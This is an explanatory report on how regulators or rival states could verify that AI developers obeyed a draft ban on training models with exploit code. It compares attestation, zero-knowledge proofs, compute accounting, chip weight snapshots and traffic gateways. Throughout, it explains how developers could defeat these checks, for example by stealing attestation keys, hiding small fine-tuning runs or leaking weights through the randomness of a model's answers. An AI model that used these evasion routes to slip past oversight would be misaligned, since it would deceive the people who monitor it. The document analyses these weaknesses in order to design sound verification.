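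A single pass or fail reveals very little, but a dishonest verifier could learn more from a series of them. It could write a program that reports a failure whenever the learning rate is above a certain value, and change that value for each run. Each run would halve the range of possible learning rates, so after ten runs the verifier would know the rate to within a thousandth of the original range. The developer will therefore want to read each program, but the verifier may want to keep its tests secret until the record is fixed. To meet both needs, the verifier could commit to its programs in advance and reveal them after the run, while the result is still sealed. The developer could then object to a program that leaks secrets but could no longer change the record.

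The cluster can be much smaller than the one that trained the model. Repeating 1 per cent of the pre-training for the larger Olmo 3 model would take about 410 chip-days, or less than a week on 64 chips. But the cluster must work with each developer's software and hardware, which Shavit expects to be difficult. He suggests that the verifier could instead ask for details missing from the record, such as extra checkpoints between two recorded ones. The developer would compute these in its own data centre, and the cluster would only have to check them.

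Both sides also have to believe that nobody has tampered with the chips. A company may accept a cluster that its own regulator runs, but rival states will worry that a chipmaker added hidden functions at its government's request. They could buy extra chips and let each side take apart a random sample, but such functions can be very hard to find. Shavit's scheme is a design, and he lists neutral clusters among the things companies and governments could start building now.

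### Confidential computing and signed records

Confidential computing would let the developer run the check in its own data centre. A suitable processor encrypts a program's memory and isolates the program even from the owner of the machine. The processor also contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement about what it ran. This is called attestation. For a check on training data, the signed statement could be

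$$\mathrm{Sign}_k\big(H(\text{program}),\; H(\text{record}),\; \text{result}\big)$$

where $k$ is the secret key and $H$ a hash function. The verifier first publishes its search program. The developer loads the program and its training record into the protected memory, and the program produces a result. The verifier then uses the manufacturer's public certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, that the program was the agreed one, and that the record matches the earlier commitment. It never receives the record.

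Attestation is vulnerable here because the developer owns the machine. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. Academic researchers demonstrated this in October 2025 with an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from systems with Intel and AMD processors. With a stolen attestation key, a developer could sign any result it liked. Intel and AMD do not design these protections to withstand physical attacks, since their usual customers worry about hackers and cloud companies, whereas in a compliance check the developer itself may be the attacker.

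Physical inspections would help, because many attacks on the chip leave visible damage. An attack on the chip's connection to memory may leave less evidence, so inspectors would also need seals and cameras around the whole server. Inspectors would still have to trust the manufacturer, which may be in the country under inspection.

Attestation also has to cover the training run itself. If the protected program only searches a folder of files, the signature does not show that the model trained on those files. The AIBoMGen platform described earlier avoids this problem by running the training and signing a bill of materials, which lists the datasets, settings and software that went into the model. A processor could then attest that the platform was running the correct software.

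A bill of materials lists digests of the training files instead of the files themselves. This keeps private files confidential but doesn't hide which public files the developer used, because a competitor can hash every well-known dataset and look for matches. Adding a secret random string to each file before hashing would prevent this, but then the verifier couldn't look for matches either until the developer disclosed the strings. AIBoMGen also requires the developer to upload its data to the platform, so the developer has to worry about theft by the platform's operator instead of by the verifier. Anyone who stole the platform's signing key could also forge records for models that the platform never trained.

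### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a trusted machine. The developer trains the model on its own computers and then produces a mathematical proof that it followed a stated rule. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or weights.

A rule might allow a model to learn only from files on an approved list. A regulator could review the files and publish a single digest for the whole list, called a Merkle root. To calculate it, software hashes every file, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one digest is left. To show that a file is on the list, the developer needs only the digests that the file's own digest joins on the way to the root. For the 9.7 billion web documents of Olmo 3, this takes 34 digests, or about a kilobyte.

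The developer also commits to the starting weights and to the weights after every update. Let $c_t$ be the commitment to the weights $W_t$, $X_t$ the batch at step $t$, $D$ the approved list and $U$ the agreed update rule. For each step, the developer proves that it knows weights and a batch for which

$$c_t = C(W_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = C(W_{t+1}), \qquad X_t \in D, \qquad W_{t+1} = U(W_t, X_t)$$

Here $C$ computes a commitment. The first two conditions tie the proof to the published commitments. The third means that every file in the batch is on the approved list, and the fourth means that the model learned only from that batch. Because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, the proofs form a chain from the starting weights to the finished model. Training on an undeclared exploit file would break the chain, because no batch of approved files would lead to the same new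 weights.

Checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives $Z$. With 10,000 rows and columns in each, a straightforward multiplication takes a trillion small multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Zr$$

This takes only 300 million multiplications, and a wrong $Z$ is very unlikely to pass. Proof systems use shortcuts like this and mask the private numbers with random ones. The verifier therefore has little work to do, but the developer has a lot, because it must express the whole calculation as equations and commit to its intermediate results.

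These shortcuts also need exact arithmetic. AI chips round their results, so $A(Br)$ and $Zr$ would differ slightly even when the chips did the calculation correctly. Most earlier systems converted the model to whole-number arithmetic first, so their proofs covered a slightly different calculation from the one the chips had performed.

### From small models to fine-tuning

The best-known early results concern running a model, which is much simpler than training one. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) collects the published figures. A system called ZKML took about an hour to prove a calculation by a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. A later system, zkLLM, took less than 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights.

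VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. It took about 250 seconds to prove one step on a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving 1.4 million steps one after another, the number in the smaller Olmo 3 model's pre-training, would take about 11 years. Each pre-training step would take even longer to prove, because it changes every weight and normally uses a much larger batch. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proving a full training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000, so a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

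*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) shows how a regulator might use such proofs. In its method, ZkAudit, the developer publishes commitments to its data and weights, with a proof that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then request any agreed calculation on the data, such as a check for a particular copyrighted image. The developer runs it privately and returns the result with a second proof that it is correct. A regulator could use this to count the files that match a list of known exploits. The team tested ZkAudit on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than leading language models. The method keeps the data and weights secret but reveals the model's architecture, which a leading developer may also want to hide.

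*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), by Akgul, Borg and colleagues, applied the idea to language models. The developer commits to a list of data sources, with a licence and a quota for each. The proof shows that the fine-tuned model came from a public starting model and that the training batches stayed within the quotas. This would suit the draft ban's limit of 100,000 tokens of exploit code after pre-training, if somebody had already labelled the exploit code. Like VeriLoRA, the system proves only updates to a small set of added weights. It also doesn't prove how the starting model was trained, although the draft ban counts that training too.

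### A blueprint for leading models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the enormous overhead comes from how earlier systems worked and can be avoided. In their design, the developer proves only a random sample of the training and never repeats the training inside the proof system.

Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model. During training, its chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step. The auditor installs network taps on the cables between the developer's machines to record hashes of the traffic. All the other hashes come from the developer, which without the taps could make up a consistent set for a run that never happened.

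Once the developer can no longer change these hashes, the auditor picks a step and some of the numbers calculated in it. The developer repeats the step on its own chips, then proves that the repeated results match the earlier hashes and that the selected numbers follow from the declared calculation. Unlike proofs in earlier systems, this one would follow the chips' own rounding rules. The auditor would learn roughly how big the model is and how many layers it has, but not its detailed architecture.

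They estimate the added cost of training for a model like Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and a budget of $100 million:

| Source of cost | Estimated share of training cost |
|---|---|
| Making every calculation exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing recent weights | Less than 0.1% |
| Total | About 2–10% |

They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months of June 2026, or by mid-2029. They think new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years.

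This is a blueprint, not a working system, and the comparison with earlier systems lists its values as "not yet measured". The first row of the table comes from tests on a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips. The estimate for hashing assumes better software than the current version, which adds 1.6 to 3.3 per cent. The total excludes models split between the chips of one machine in a way that requires constant communication. Making that communication repeatable currently reduces its speed by 64 to 89 per cent.

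They list thirteen open problems:

| Area | What remains to be done |
|---|---|
| Proofs | Replace sampling with a cheaper mathematical check; simplify the equations; prove the gradient calculation for at least a million weights |
| Repeatable calculation | Speed up the attention part of the model; support different types of chip |
| Independent evidence | Build an open network tap that is fast enough; match network traffic to the model's calculations; observe traffic inside each machine; tell faulty chips from cheating |
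| Wider use | Cover models that use only some of their weights for each token; reinforcement learning; training across several data centres; automatic translation of ordinary training code |

The gradient proof is the most serious of these. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated one at that size, and that they would have to rethink the design if such a proof turned out to be impossible. But they credit VeriLoRA with proving gradient calculations on a much larger model, so they presumably mean a proof that uses the chips' own arithmetic. The gap in reinforcement learning matters most for the ban on exploit code, because a model may write its own exploits during that stage.

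Even if the design works, sampling limits what it can prove. The auditor would check 4,605 numbers from a set of results. If 1 per cent of the set is wrong, this check would almost always catch an error, but if only one number in a million is wrong, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. Sampling steps has the same weakness here as in replays, because a developer can confine its undeclared exploit files to one or two steps. Proving every step would close this gap, but the design needs little computation only because it doesn't do that.

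The design would also let a developer promise in advance that a public classifier will flag less than a certain share of its data. It would prove this from a random sample, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. For 95 per cent confidence that the true share is no more than $\epsilon$ above the share in the sample, the sample size must be

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{2\epsilon^2}$$

The formula requires about 15,000 items for a margin of one percentage point, and 1.5 trillion for a margin of one in a million, the draft ban's limit. This is a larger sample than necessary for rare content, and the 10 million random positions discussed earlier would be a much better test. But the developer would have to run the classifier inside the proof for each position. If the classifier is public, a developer can also rewrite its exploits until the classifier detects none of them.

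### If the cryptography has flaws

All of these methods except supervised inspection depend on cryptography. If an AI company discovered a weakness in a widely used hash function, signature scheme or proof system and told nobody, it could cheat checks that verifiers still trusted, and it might itself be subject to those checks.

If a developer secretly knew how to create two files with the same digest, it could commit to both a harmless file and an exploit file, and later show the verifier whichever it preferred. A commitment made before the developer discovered the method would be safer, because the developer would have to find a second file that matched an already fixed digest, which is harder. Publishing digests from two unrelated hash functions would also help, since a false file would have to match both. A flaw in a proof system would be worse, because the developer could prove false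 statements. The verifier could require developers to keep their records so that they could repeat the proofs with a better system.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the verifier learns | Main cost | What the two sides must trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised inspection | What its experts see in the room | Expert time and legal disputes | The developer's computer and the experts' discretion | In use |
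| Trusted cluster | Pass or fail | Shared chips and repeated training | The cluster's hardware and software | Design |
| Confidential computing | The result and which program ran | Suitable chips and physical security | The chipmaker, and that nobody has tampered with the machine | On sale, with known attacks |
| Signed bill of materials | Digests, settings and software | Uploading data to a platform | The platform's operator | Prototype |
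| Zero-knowledge proof | That the stated claim is true | Computing the proofs | The cryptography and the public checking program | Prototypes for small models and fine-tuning; blueprint for leading models |

A national regulator could act without waiting for better cryptography by combining a supervised inspection with a commitment made before training. It could bring its own computer to the inspection so that the developer doesn't control the search. Between rival states, a trusted cluster looks like the most realistic option for the next few years, because confidential computing relies on a few chipmakers and zero-knowledge proofs are not ready for leading models. States could also combine methods, such as a trusted cluster and an attested chip, so that a developer would have to defeat two different kinds of protection to deceive them.

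### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even if the cryptography is sound and the developer proves every step, the proof establishes only the statement as written. For the approved list, that statement is that every batch came from files under a certain Merkle root. If the regulator approved the list without noticing that it included an archive of exploits, a model trained on that archive would pass with a correct proof.

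The same is true of a proof based on a classifier. The draft ban limits the amount of working exploit code, but the proof shows only that the classifier flagged less than one token per million. If the classifier misses half of all exploits, a developer could train on almost twice the legal amount and still prove truthfully that it met the stated condition. Secrecy makes such a mistake harder to notice, because no outsider reads the files the classifier got wrong.

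A proof system can't check some legal conditions itself. Under the draft ban, a laboratory has to run a suspicious passage and may repair up to ten lines. A proof system can't make those repairs, but the laboratory could sign a verdict for each passage it has tested. The developer could then prove that every suspicious passage in its corpus has a signed verdict, and that those found to be exploits stay below the limit. The laboratory would have to see the passages, so the developer would again have to trust people with part of its data, and the verifier would have to rely on their judgement.

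## Showing that nothing was left out of the record

An authentic record can show that a declared run followed the rules, but not that the developer didn't later fine-tune a copy of the model on exploit code. The draft ban applies to every general-purpose language model the developer trains, so the developer has to prove that no other run broke the ban.

The training record can't prove that nothing was left out, because a second training run leaves no trace in it. Tests on a finished model may give hints about its training, but a verifier can't test a fine-tuned copy that the developer keeps secret.

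The verifier therefore has to monitor something that every run needs. Baker and colleagues note that training data and algorithms take up little space and are easy to hide, while electricity, water and engineers are also needed for other work. They consider high-end AI chips easier to track, because these have fewer other uses and training a leading model takes thousands of them.

### Accounting for computing power

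Compute accounting compares the work a developer's chips did with the work its declared runs needed. If the two match, the chips had no time left for a large hidden run. This holds only if the verifier knows about all the chips, the declared runs are genuine, and the verifier can estimate how much chip time each run should take.

The estimate is difficult because chips rarely work at full speed. Their utilisation, the share of their theoretical speed that goes into the model's calculations, can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. If a run needs $O$ operations, a chip can theoretically perform $a$ operations a day, and $u$ is the utilisation, then

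$$\text{chip-days} = \frac{O}{a\,u}$$

Suppose a developer declares a run of $10^{25}$ operations on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that can perform about $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations a day. The run takes about 289,000 chip-days at 40 per cent utilisation and 231,000 at 50 per cent. A developer that reaches 50 per cent but reports 40 could therefore use about 58,000 chip-days for undeclared training, enough to pre-train the smaller Olmo 3 model about ten times.

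To prevent this, the verifier could assume that every run was about as efficient as the best similar runs. But an honest developer with slow software would then appear to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a developer speed up its software, although a state may not want to help a rival this way.

The verifier could also estimate the work from the chips' electricity use:

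$$\text{operations} = \int_{t_a}^{t_b} P(t)\,E(t)\,dt$$

Here $P(t)$ is the power that the chips draw at time $t$, and $E(t)$ is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. A meter can measure $P$, but $E$ depends on the type of calculation, the chip's clock speed and the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 1 per cent error equals the work of 1,000 chips.

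Another approach is to compare power use over time with the pattern the declared run should produce. This could reveal a different kind of job even if the total energy use looks right, but nobody knows how easily a developer could imitate the expected pattern.

Developers can also pad their declarations. They might report one experiment twice, or submit code with pointless calculations that they never ran. The verifier would have to look for near-identical runs and unnecessary code. It would also have to account for chips used for answering customers' questions or running scientific simulations, because a developer could report a secret training run as either.

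### Weight snapshots on chips

Shavit proposes a way to find hidden runs without measuring every chip's work. The chips themselves would keep occasional evidence of what they were training:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage.
2. The firmware keeps a digest of the copy on the chip, where the developer can't change it.
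3. An inspector chooses some of the developer's chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the digests.
4. For each digest, the developer has to produce the copied weights and a training record that leads to them.
5. The verifier tests whether the record is authentic and whether the data in it complied with the rules.

Snapshots of the weights have to be taken at random moments because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only part of it. That part still has millions or billions of values, and Shavit thinks it would be very hard to invent a different but believable training run that produces exactly the same values, though nobody has proved this.

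This system makes it risky to leave a run out of the declarations, because any chip that took part may hold a digest the developer can't explain. The developer also has to keep records of small runs, since a snapshot alone doesn't show how large a run was.

The inspector needs a register of who owns each chip. Shavit would start it at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. The register would then track each chip until it was destroyed. If a large number went missing, the last registered owner would have to explain the loss.

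This scheme is a design with several unsolved problems. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The firmware has to identify which part of the memory contains the weights, and it can't easily tell training from other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips at first and press developers to include more of them in the scheme over time. Until then, a developer could use the exempt chips for its hidden run.

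### How many chips to inspect

An inspector doesn't have to check every chip, because a large run uses many chips and one incriminating snapshot is enough. Shavit calculates the necessary sample as

$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\!\left(1-\dfrac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right)\right)}\cdot\frac{T_m}{T}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $s$ | Chips to inspect in each inspection period |
| $p$ | Desired chance of catching the run |
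| $H$ | Number of operations that makes a run "large" |
| $a$ | Operations one chip can perform per day |
| $T$ | Length of the run in days |
| $C$ | Number of chips the developer owns |
| $f$ | Average number of snapshots per chip per day |
| $T_m$ | Length of the inspection period in days |

The fraction $H/(aTC)$ is the share of the developer's chips that the run must occupy, and $1-e^{-fT_m}$ is the chance that a chip takes at least one snapshot during the inspection period.

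One of Shavit's examples is "Chinchilla-280B", a projected model named after DeepMind's Chinchilla. Training it would take $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or about 115,000 days of work for one H100. To finish in 30 days, a developer with 100,000 chips would have to use about 3,800 of them, or 3.8 per cent. With one snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those chips would take at least one during the month. A randomly chosen chip would therefore have about a 3.6 per cent chance of holding evidence. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, the inspector needs

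$$s \ge \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-0.0363)} \approx 62$$

chips a month. This comes to about 758 a year, while Shavit's table gives 771. The small difference comes from the length of the run. The table's figure matches a run spread over a year, which uses fewer chips at a time but gives the inspector more chances to find one.

These figures date from 2023. With chips three times as fast as the H100, the same run would need only a third as many, and the inspector would have to check about 189 a month. Shavit also estimated that monitoring 10 million such chips worldwide for a run of this size would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

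Smaller runs require far more inspections. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, the table lists 24,300 inspections a year for a developer with 100,000 chips. The guarantee also applies only to runs at least twice the threshold $H$. A snapshot from the first $H$ operations does not prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there and stayed within the limit.

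### Six layers of verification

Snapshots depend on chips that the developer can't tamper with undetected. Baker and colleagues look for ways to avoid depending on any single technology. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle check a developer's declarations without the others:

| Layer | Possible sign of a hidden run | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A missing certificate for a job | The clearest view of what chips do | Insecure chips may need replacing |
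| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared jobs | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Too much power use or chip time | Can be added to existing chips | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the run | Quick to set up | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Employees contradict each other | Quick to set up | Some people lie well |
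| National intelligence | Intercepted messages or a secret source | Doesn't need the developer's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

In the first layer, a chip would sign a certificate for each job and keep a count. If a developer deleted a certificate, the remaining certificates would no longer match the count. However, researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of commercial chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

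Taps and sensors avoid that expense because they are separate devices that both sides can examine. A tap on a fast connection can collect a terabyte in ten seconds or less, so it would have to store only a random sample. The verifier can't use encrypted traffic unless the developer shares the key inside a secure checking system.

The other three layers depend on people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Hiding a project of that size would require many people to keep quiet. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer regularly send its relevant employees to an office secured by the verifier. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the developer couldn't tell who had reported something. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent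 of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. But if AI systems do more of the work, fewer people will need to know about a secret run.

Using several layers together makes large runs much easier to detect. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a run, and their failures were independent, the combined chance would be 87.5 per cent. If a run were so small that each layer had only a 2 per cent chance of detecting it, the combined chance for all six layers would be about 11 per cent.

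None of the technical layers is ready to stop a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around them until there is much more research and testing.

### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

More recent work focuses on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that computes digests of all data going in or out. The developer stores the data, and the verifier receives only the digests. Later, the verifier picks some digests, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure checking facility and show which declared job produced it.

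Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive glass splitter gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the developer can confirm that it contains only digests. The gateway also sends data packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites spare fields in their headers, because a developer could otherwise hide a message in the timing or the fields.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of a secret run from leaving the data centre, not to prevent the run itself, and at present it can't stop them completely. AI models choose their words partly at random, and a developer could use some of that randomness to encode information in ordinary answers to customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second in this way, even if the verifier replayed the answers. At that rate, leaking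 a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights would take about 47 minutes. Making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

So far, the gateway exists only as a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre connection carries 100,000. The team expects building a demonstration device to take a few engineers several months.

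Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, fits such a gateway into a larger system for rival states. This working draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It combines parts at very different stages of development:

| Part of the system | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
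| Devices that record traffic | Commercial products, including 60 devices on Deutsche Börse's exchange network | A version that withstands attacks by states |
| Device that removes hidden messages | A prototype built from a programmable network switch | A version in simple, fixed hardware |
| Checks that a machine's memory holds only declared data | Early experiments | A way to tell one server's memory from another's |
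| Exact replay of a model's answers | A proof of concept on a model with 4 billion weights | Faster software |
| Isolated computers for checking records | Similar systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | A tested system for AI |
| Protection against radio and power-line leaks | Standards for rooms that hold secrets | Cheap equipment for whole data centres |

Cankaya argues that totals, such as the number of operations or the share of computing spent on training, provide too little information about compliance. The draft system is therefore meant to identify each calculation by a model. This argument is persuasive for a ban on exploit code, because two runs with the same total can use completely different data.

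Training is harder to monitor in this way than the use of a finished model. A group of a few hundred chips can answer customers without exchanging much data with other groups, so a gateway around each group is practical. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange gradients, so the verifier would have to put the gateway around the whole cluster or tap much faster internal connections.

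### Runs too small to find

All these methods work best when the forbidden activity is large, which is why Baker and colleagues consider a rule on 90 per cent of a leading model's training data verifiable but are less sure about a rule on all of it. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, 10 per cent of the pre-training data is about 590 billion tokens, which take a lot of chip time to train on. The draft ban's limit after pre-training is 100,000 tokens, and fine-tuning a model of Olmo 3's size on that many takes about $4 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or roughly ten seconds on one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation.

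A violation that small may not teach the model much. But the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which used 305 million tokens, took only about ten hours on a single chip. At Shavit's rate of one snapshot every ten days, that chip would have about a 4 per cent chance of taking a snapshot during the run. Inspecting every chip wouldn't raise that chance. For a 95 per cent chance, chips would have to take snapshots 72 times as often, and inspectors would still have to find the right chip.

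The developer could also use chips that nobody monitors. Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s small enough to be effectively undetectable, and calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge for verification. People can fine-tune many smaller models on consumer hardware. Shavit rejects monitoring such hardware because governments would have to watch what people do on their personal computers.

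A larger model needs more computing, but not enough to change the conclusion. Fine-tuning a model with 405 billion weights on the same 305 million tokens would take 64 H100s about eight hours. This is about 0.02 per cent of one day's chip time in a cluster of 100,000 chips, far less than the daily variation that Meta observed.

A verifier can still check the narrower claim that every model in large-scale use has a declared training history, which Baker and colleagues suggest requiring. The verifier could take a random sample of a service's answers and replay them with the declared weights. If the developer had secretly replaced the model with a copy fine-tuned on exploits, the answers wouldn't match. Serving millions of customers is also much harder to hide than fine-tuning, because it takes far more computing.

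Lawmakers could rewrite the ban to forbid offering a model to the public without an unbroken record from its starting weights to the released version. This would remove much of the commercial reason to cheat, since a company couldn't sell the forbidden model. It would do little to stop a state that wants a private model for a small team of hackers.

### Learning from another model's output

A complete record of a model's training can also leave out forbidden data that reached the model through another model. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's output, as in the subliminal learning experiments described earlier. Suppose the teacher learned from 50 million tokens of exploit code. If it writes working exploits for the student, those count under the draft ban like any others. If it writes explanations of attacks, or ordinary programs that handle memory errors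 unusually well, none of that text counts, although the student may still learn something that helps it break into computers.

Generating this text is hard to distinguish from normal business. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a teacher with 405 billion weights needs about $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations to write a billion tokens. That is roughly nine days for one H100 at full speed, though text generation is usually much less efficient. A company that answers millions of questions a day could easily hide that computation among its normal traffic. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose wouldn't help if teacher and student were in the same data centre, because the text would never pass through it.

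A student model's training record should name the teacher model that produced each batch of synthetic data, and include a digest of the teacher's weights and the instructions it received. A verifier with access to the teacher could regenerate a sample of the data and compare it with the original. The verifier would also need the teacher's training record to find out whether the teacher was trained on exploit code. A developer that buys text from another company's model usually has neither the weights nor the training record.

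Even with both, the law has to specify how much of the teacher's training counts as part of the student's. Counting all 50 million tokens would be simple, but a student whose data included just one harmless paragraph from the teacher would then break the ban. A threshold, such as counting a teacher only if it wrote more than 1 per cent of the student's data, would avoid this absurd result. But subliminal learning occurred with only 10,000 short examples, which would be far below the threshold.

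Reinforcement learning adds another indirect route, because developers often use a second model to score the first model's attempts. If the scoring model has learned from exploits, it could reward small steps towards an attack, and the first model would get better at attacks even if the training corpus contained no exploits. The record therefore has to identify the scoring model as well as the tasks.

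Attempts from one reinforcement learning run can also become fine-tuning data for another. Suppose a model writes 5,000 exploits during a security exercise, and the developer abandons that version but saves the text. The released model's record would show no problem until the developer used the saved exploits, perhaps in an undeclared run. If the developer declared abandoned runs as well as successful ones, the verifier would at least know that this text exists.

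The draft's exemption for classifiers that filter out exploit code would also have to apply here, so that a filter's training data didn't count as part of the student's history.

### How far back the record must reach

For the weights, the record has to go back to the random numbers that training started from. Otherwise, a developer could train on exploits for a month, call the result its "starting weights" and begin the record there. Shavit would require developers to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known method. The verifier could then repeat the calculation and confirm that the starting weights contain no earlier training.

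Keeping such a long record would cost very little compared with training the model, even with secure storage and backups. A thousand checkpoints of a model with 405 billion weights fill about 810 terabytes, not counting the optimizer's running averages. At the price Baker and colleagues give for ordinary solid-state drives, $90 for two terabytes, the drives alone would cost about $36,000.

Tracing the record back to the beginning is much less practical for models that supplied text. If every model learned from two teachers, four generations would include 30 teachers. A complete record is also impossible, because many web pages contain text from AI models that nobody can identify. A law could require records for the immediate teachers and rely on a content search for everything else. A developer could get around this by placing an extra model between the forbidden teacher and the student,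 although this would require paying for extra training and some of the skill would probably be lost.

Developers may not have kept full records for models older than the law, and a record assembled years later lacks the early commitments that make forgery difficult. The draft ban counts all earlier training, which would force many developers to start again from random weights. A more lenient law could exempt existing models, but developers might then claim that a new model was an old one. To prevent this, the law could exempt only models whose developers had published a digest of the weights before it took effect. With the draft's starting date, any model whose digest was not public by 31 December 2027 would need a full record.

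## What the finished model reveals about its training data

A developer may have lost the training record, refuse to hand it over, or produce one that the verifier doesn't believe. The verifier then has to work from the model itself. Some tests need only an account for querying the model, while others need the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which developers often keep private.

| Method | Question | What the verifier needs | What it can show |
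|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim extraction | Can the model reproduce this text? | Access to the model's answers and a copy of the text | Use |
| Membership inference | Was this item in the training data? | Token probabilities, and for the strongest tests many similar models | Weak evidence of use |
| Dataset inference | Was this collection in the training data? | Token probabilities and comparable texts that the developer never had | Use, if the texts really are comparable |
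| Planted markers | Did the model learn this random string? | Token probabilities and a marker published before the developer collected its data | Use, with a known false-alarm rate |

None of these methods can show that a developer did not use a text, because a model can train on it without keeping any trace that current tests detect.

### Verbatim extraction

To test for extraction, a tester usually gives the model the opening of a text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering 97.5 per cent of one book almost verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the first Harry Potter book, the longest near-verbatim passage was 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 821 words from GPT-4.1.

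Extracting a text from a model is convincing evidence that the model was trained on it when chance can't explain the match. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) recommends using a short prompt and looking for a long output that is hard to guess. Exploit code can fail this standard because the flaw determines much of what an exploit must do, so a capable model might write similar code without having seen the original. A verifier should therefore look for arbitrary details, such as a misspelt variable name or a joke in a comment. The verifier should also make sure the model can't search the web during the test.

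If the model reproduces a complete 2,000-token exploit, it almost certainly trained on a copy of it. That would prove a violation of a law against all exploit code, but not of the draft ban. To prove that the smaller Olmo 3 model exceeded the draft's pre-training limit, the verifier would have to extract nearly 3,000 different files of this length. Fifty-one files would exceed the limit for later stages, but the verifier couldn't tell from the output when the model learned them.

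Failing to extract a text from a model is very weak evidence that the model didn't train on it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, examined the 1,000 texts that their best test rated most likely to be in the training data of a model with 140 million weights. The model had trained on 713 of them. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

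### Membership inference

Membership inference looks for a fainter trace. A model usually has a slightly lower loss on text it trained on, but it also has a low loss on predictable text, such as a standard software licence. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this by training many reference models, some with the text $x$ and some without it. It then compares how well each group explains the loss $\ell$ of the model under investigation:

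$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained on } x)}{p(\ell \mid \text{not trained on } x)}$$

A high ratio suggests that the model trained on $x$. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced LiRA and argued that researchers should judge such tests by how many training texts they find at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1 per cent, because a test can beat guessing on average without identifying any text with confidence.

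Many studies instead report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to run LiRA on models of 10 million to 1 billion weights, using up to about 20 billion tokens. When they trained each model once on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. The AUC was 0.753 for a model with 140 million weights trained once on about a million texts, a seventh of what the rule suggests. More passes over the training data also raised the AUC, which was about 0.8 after ten passes for a model of this size. Many verdicts on single texts could flip if the researchers changed only the random seed.

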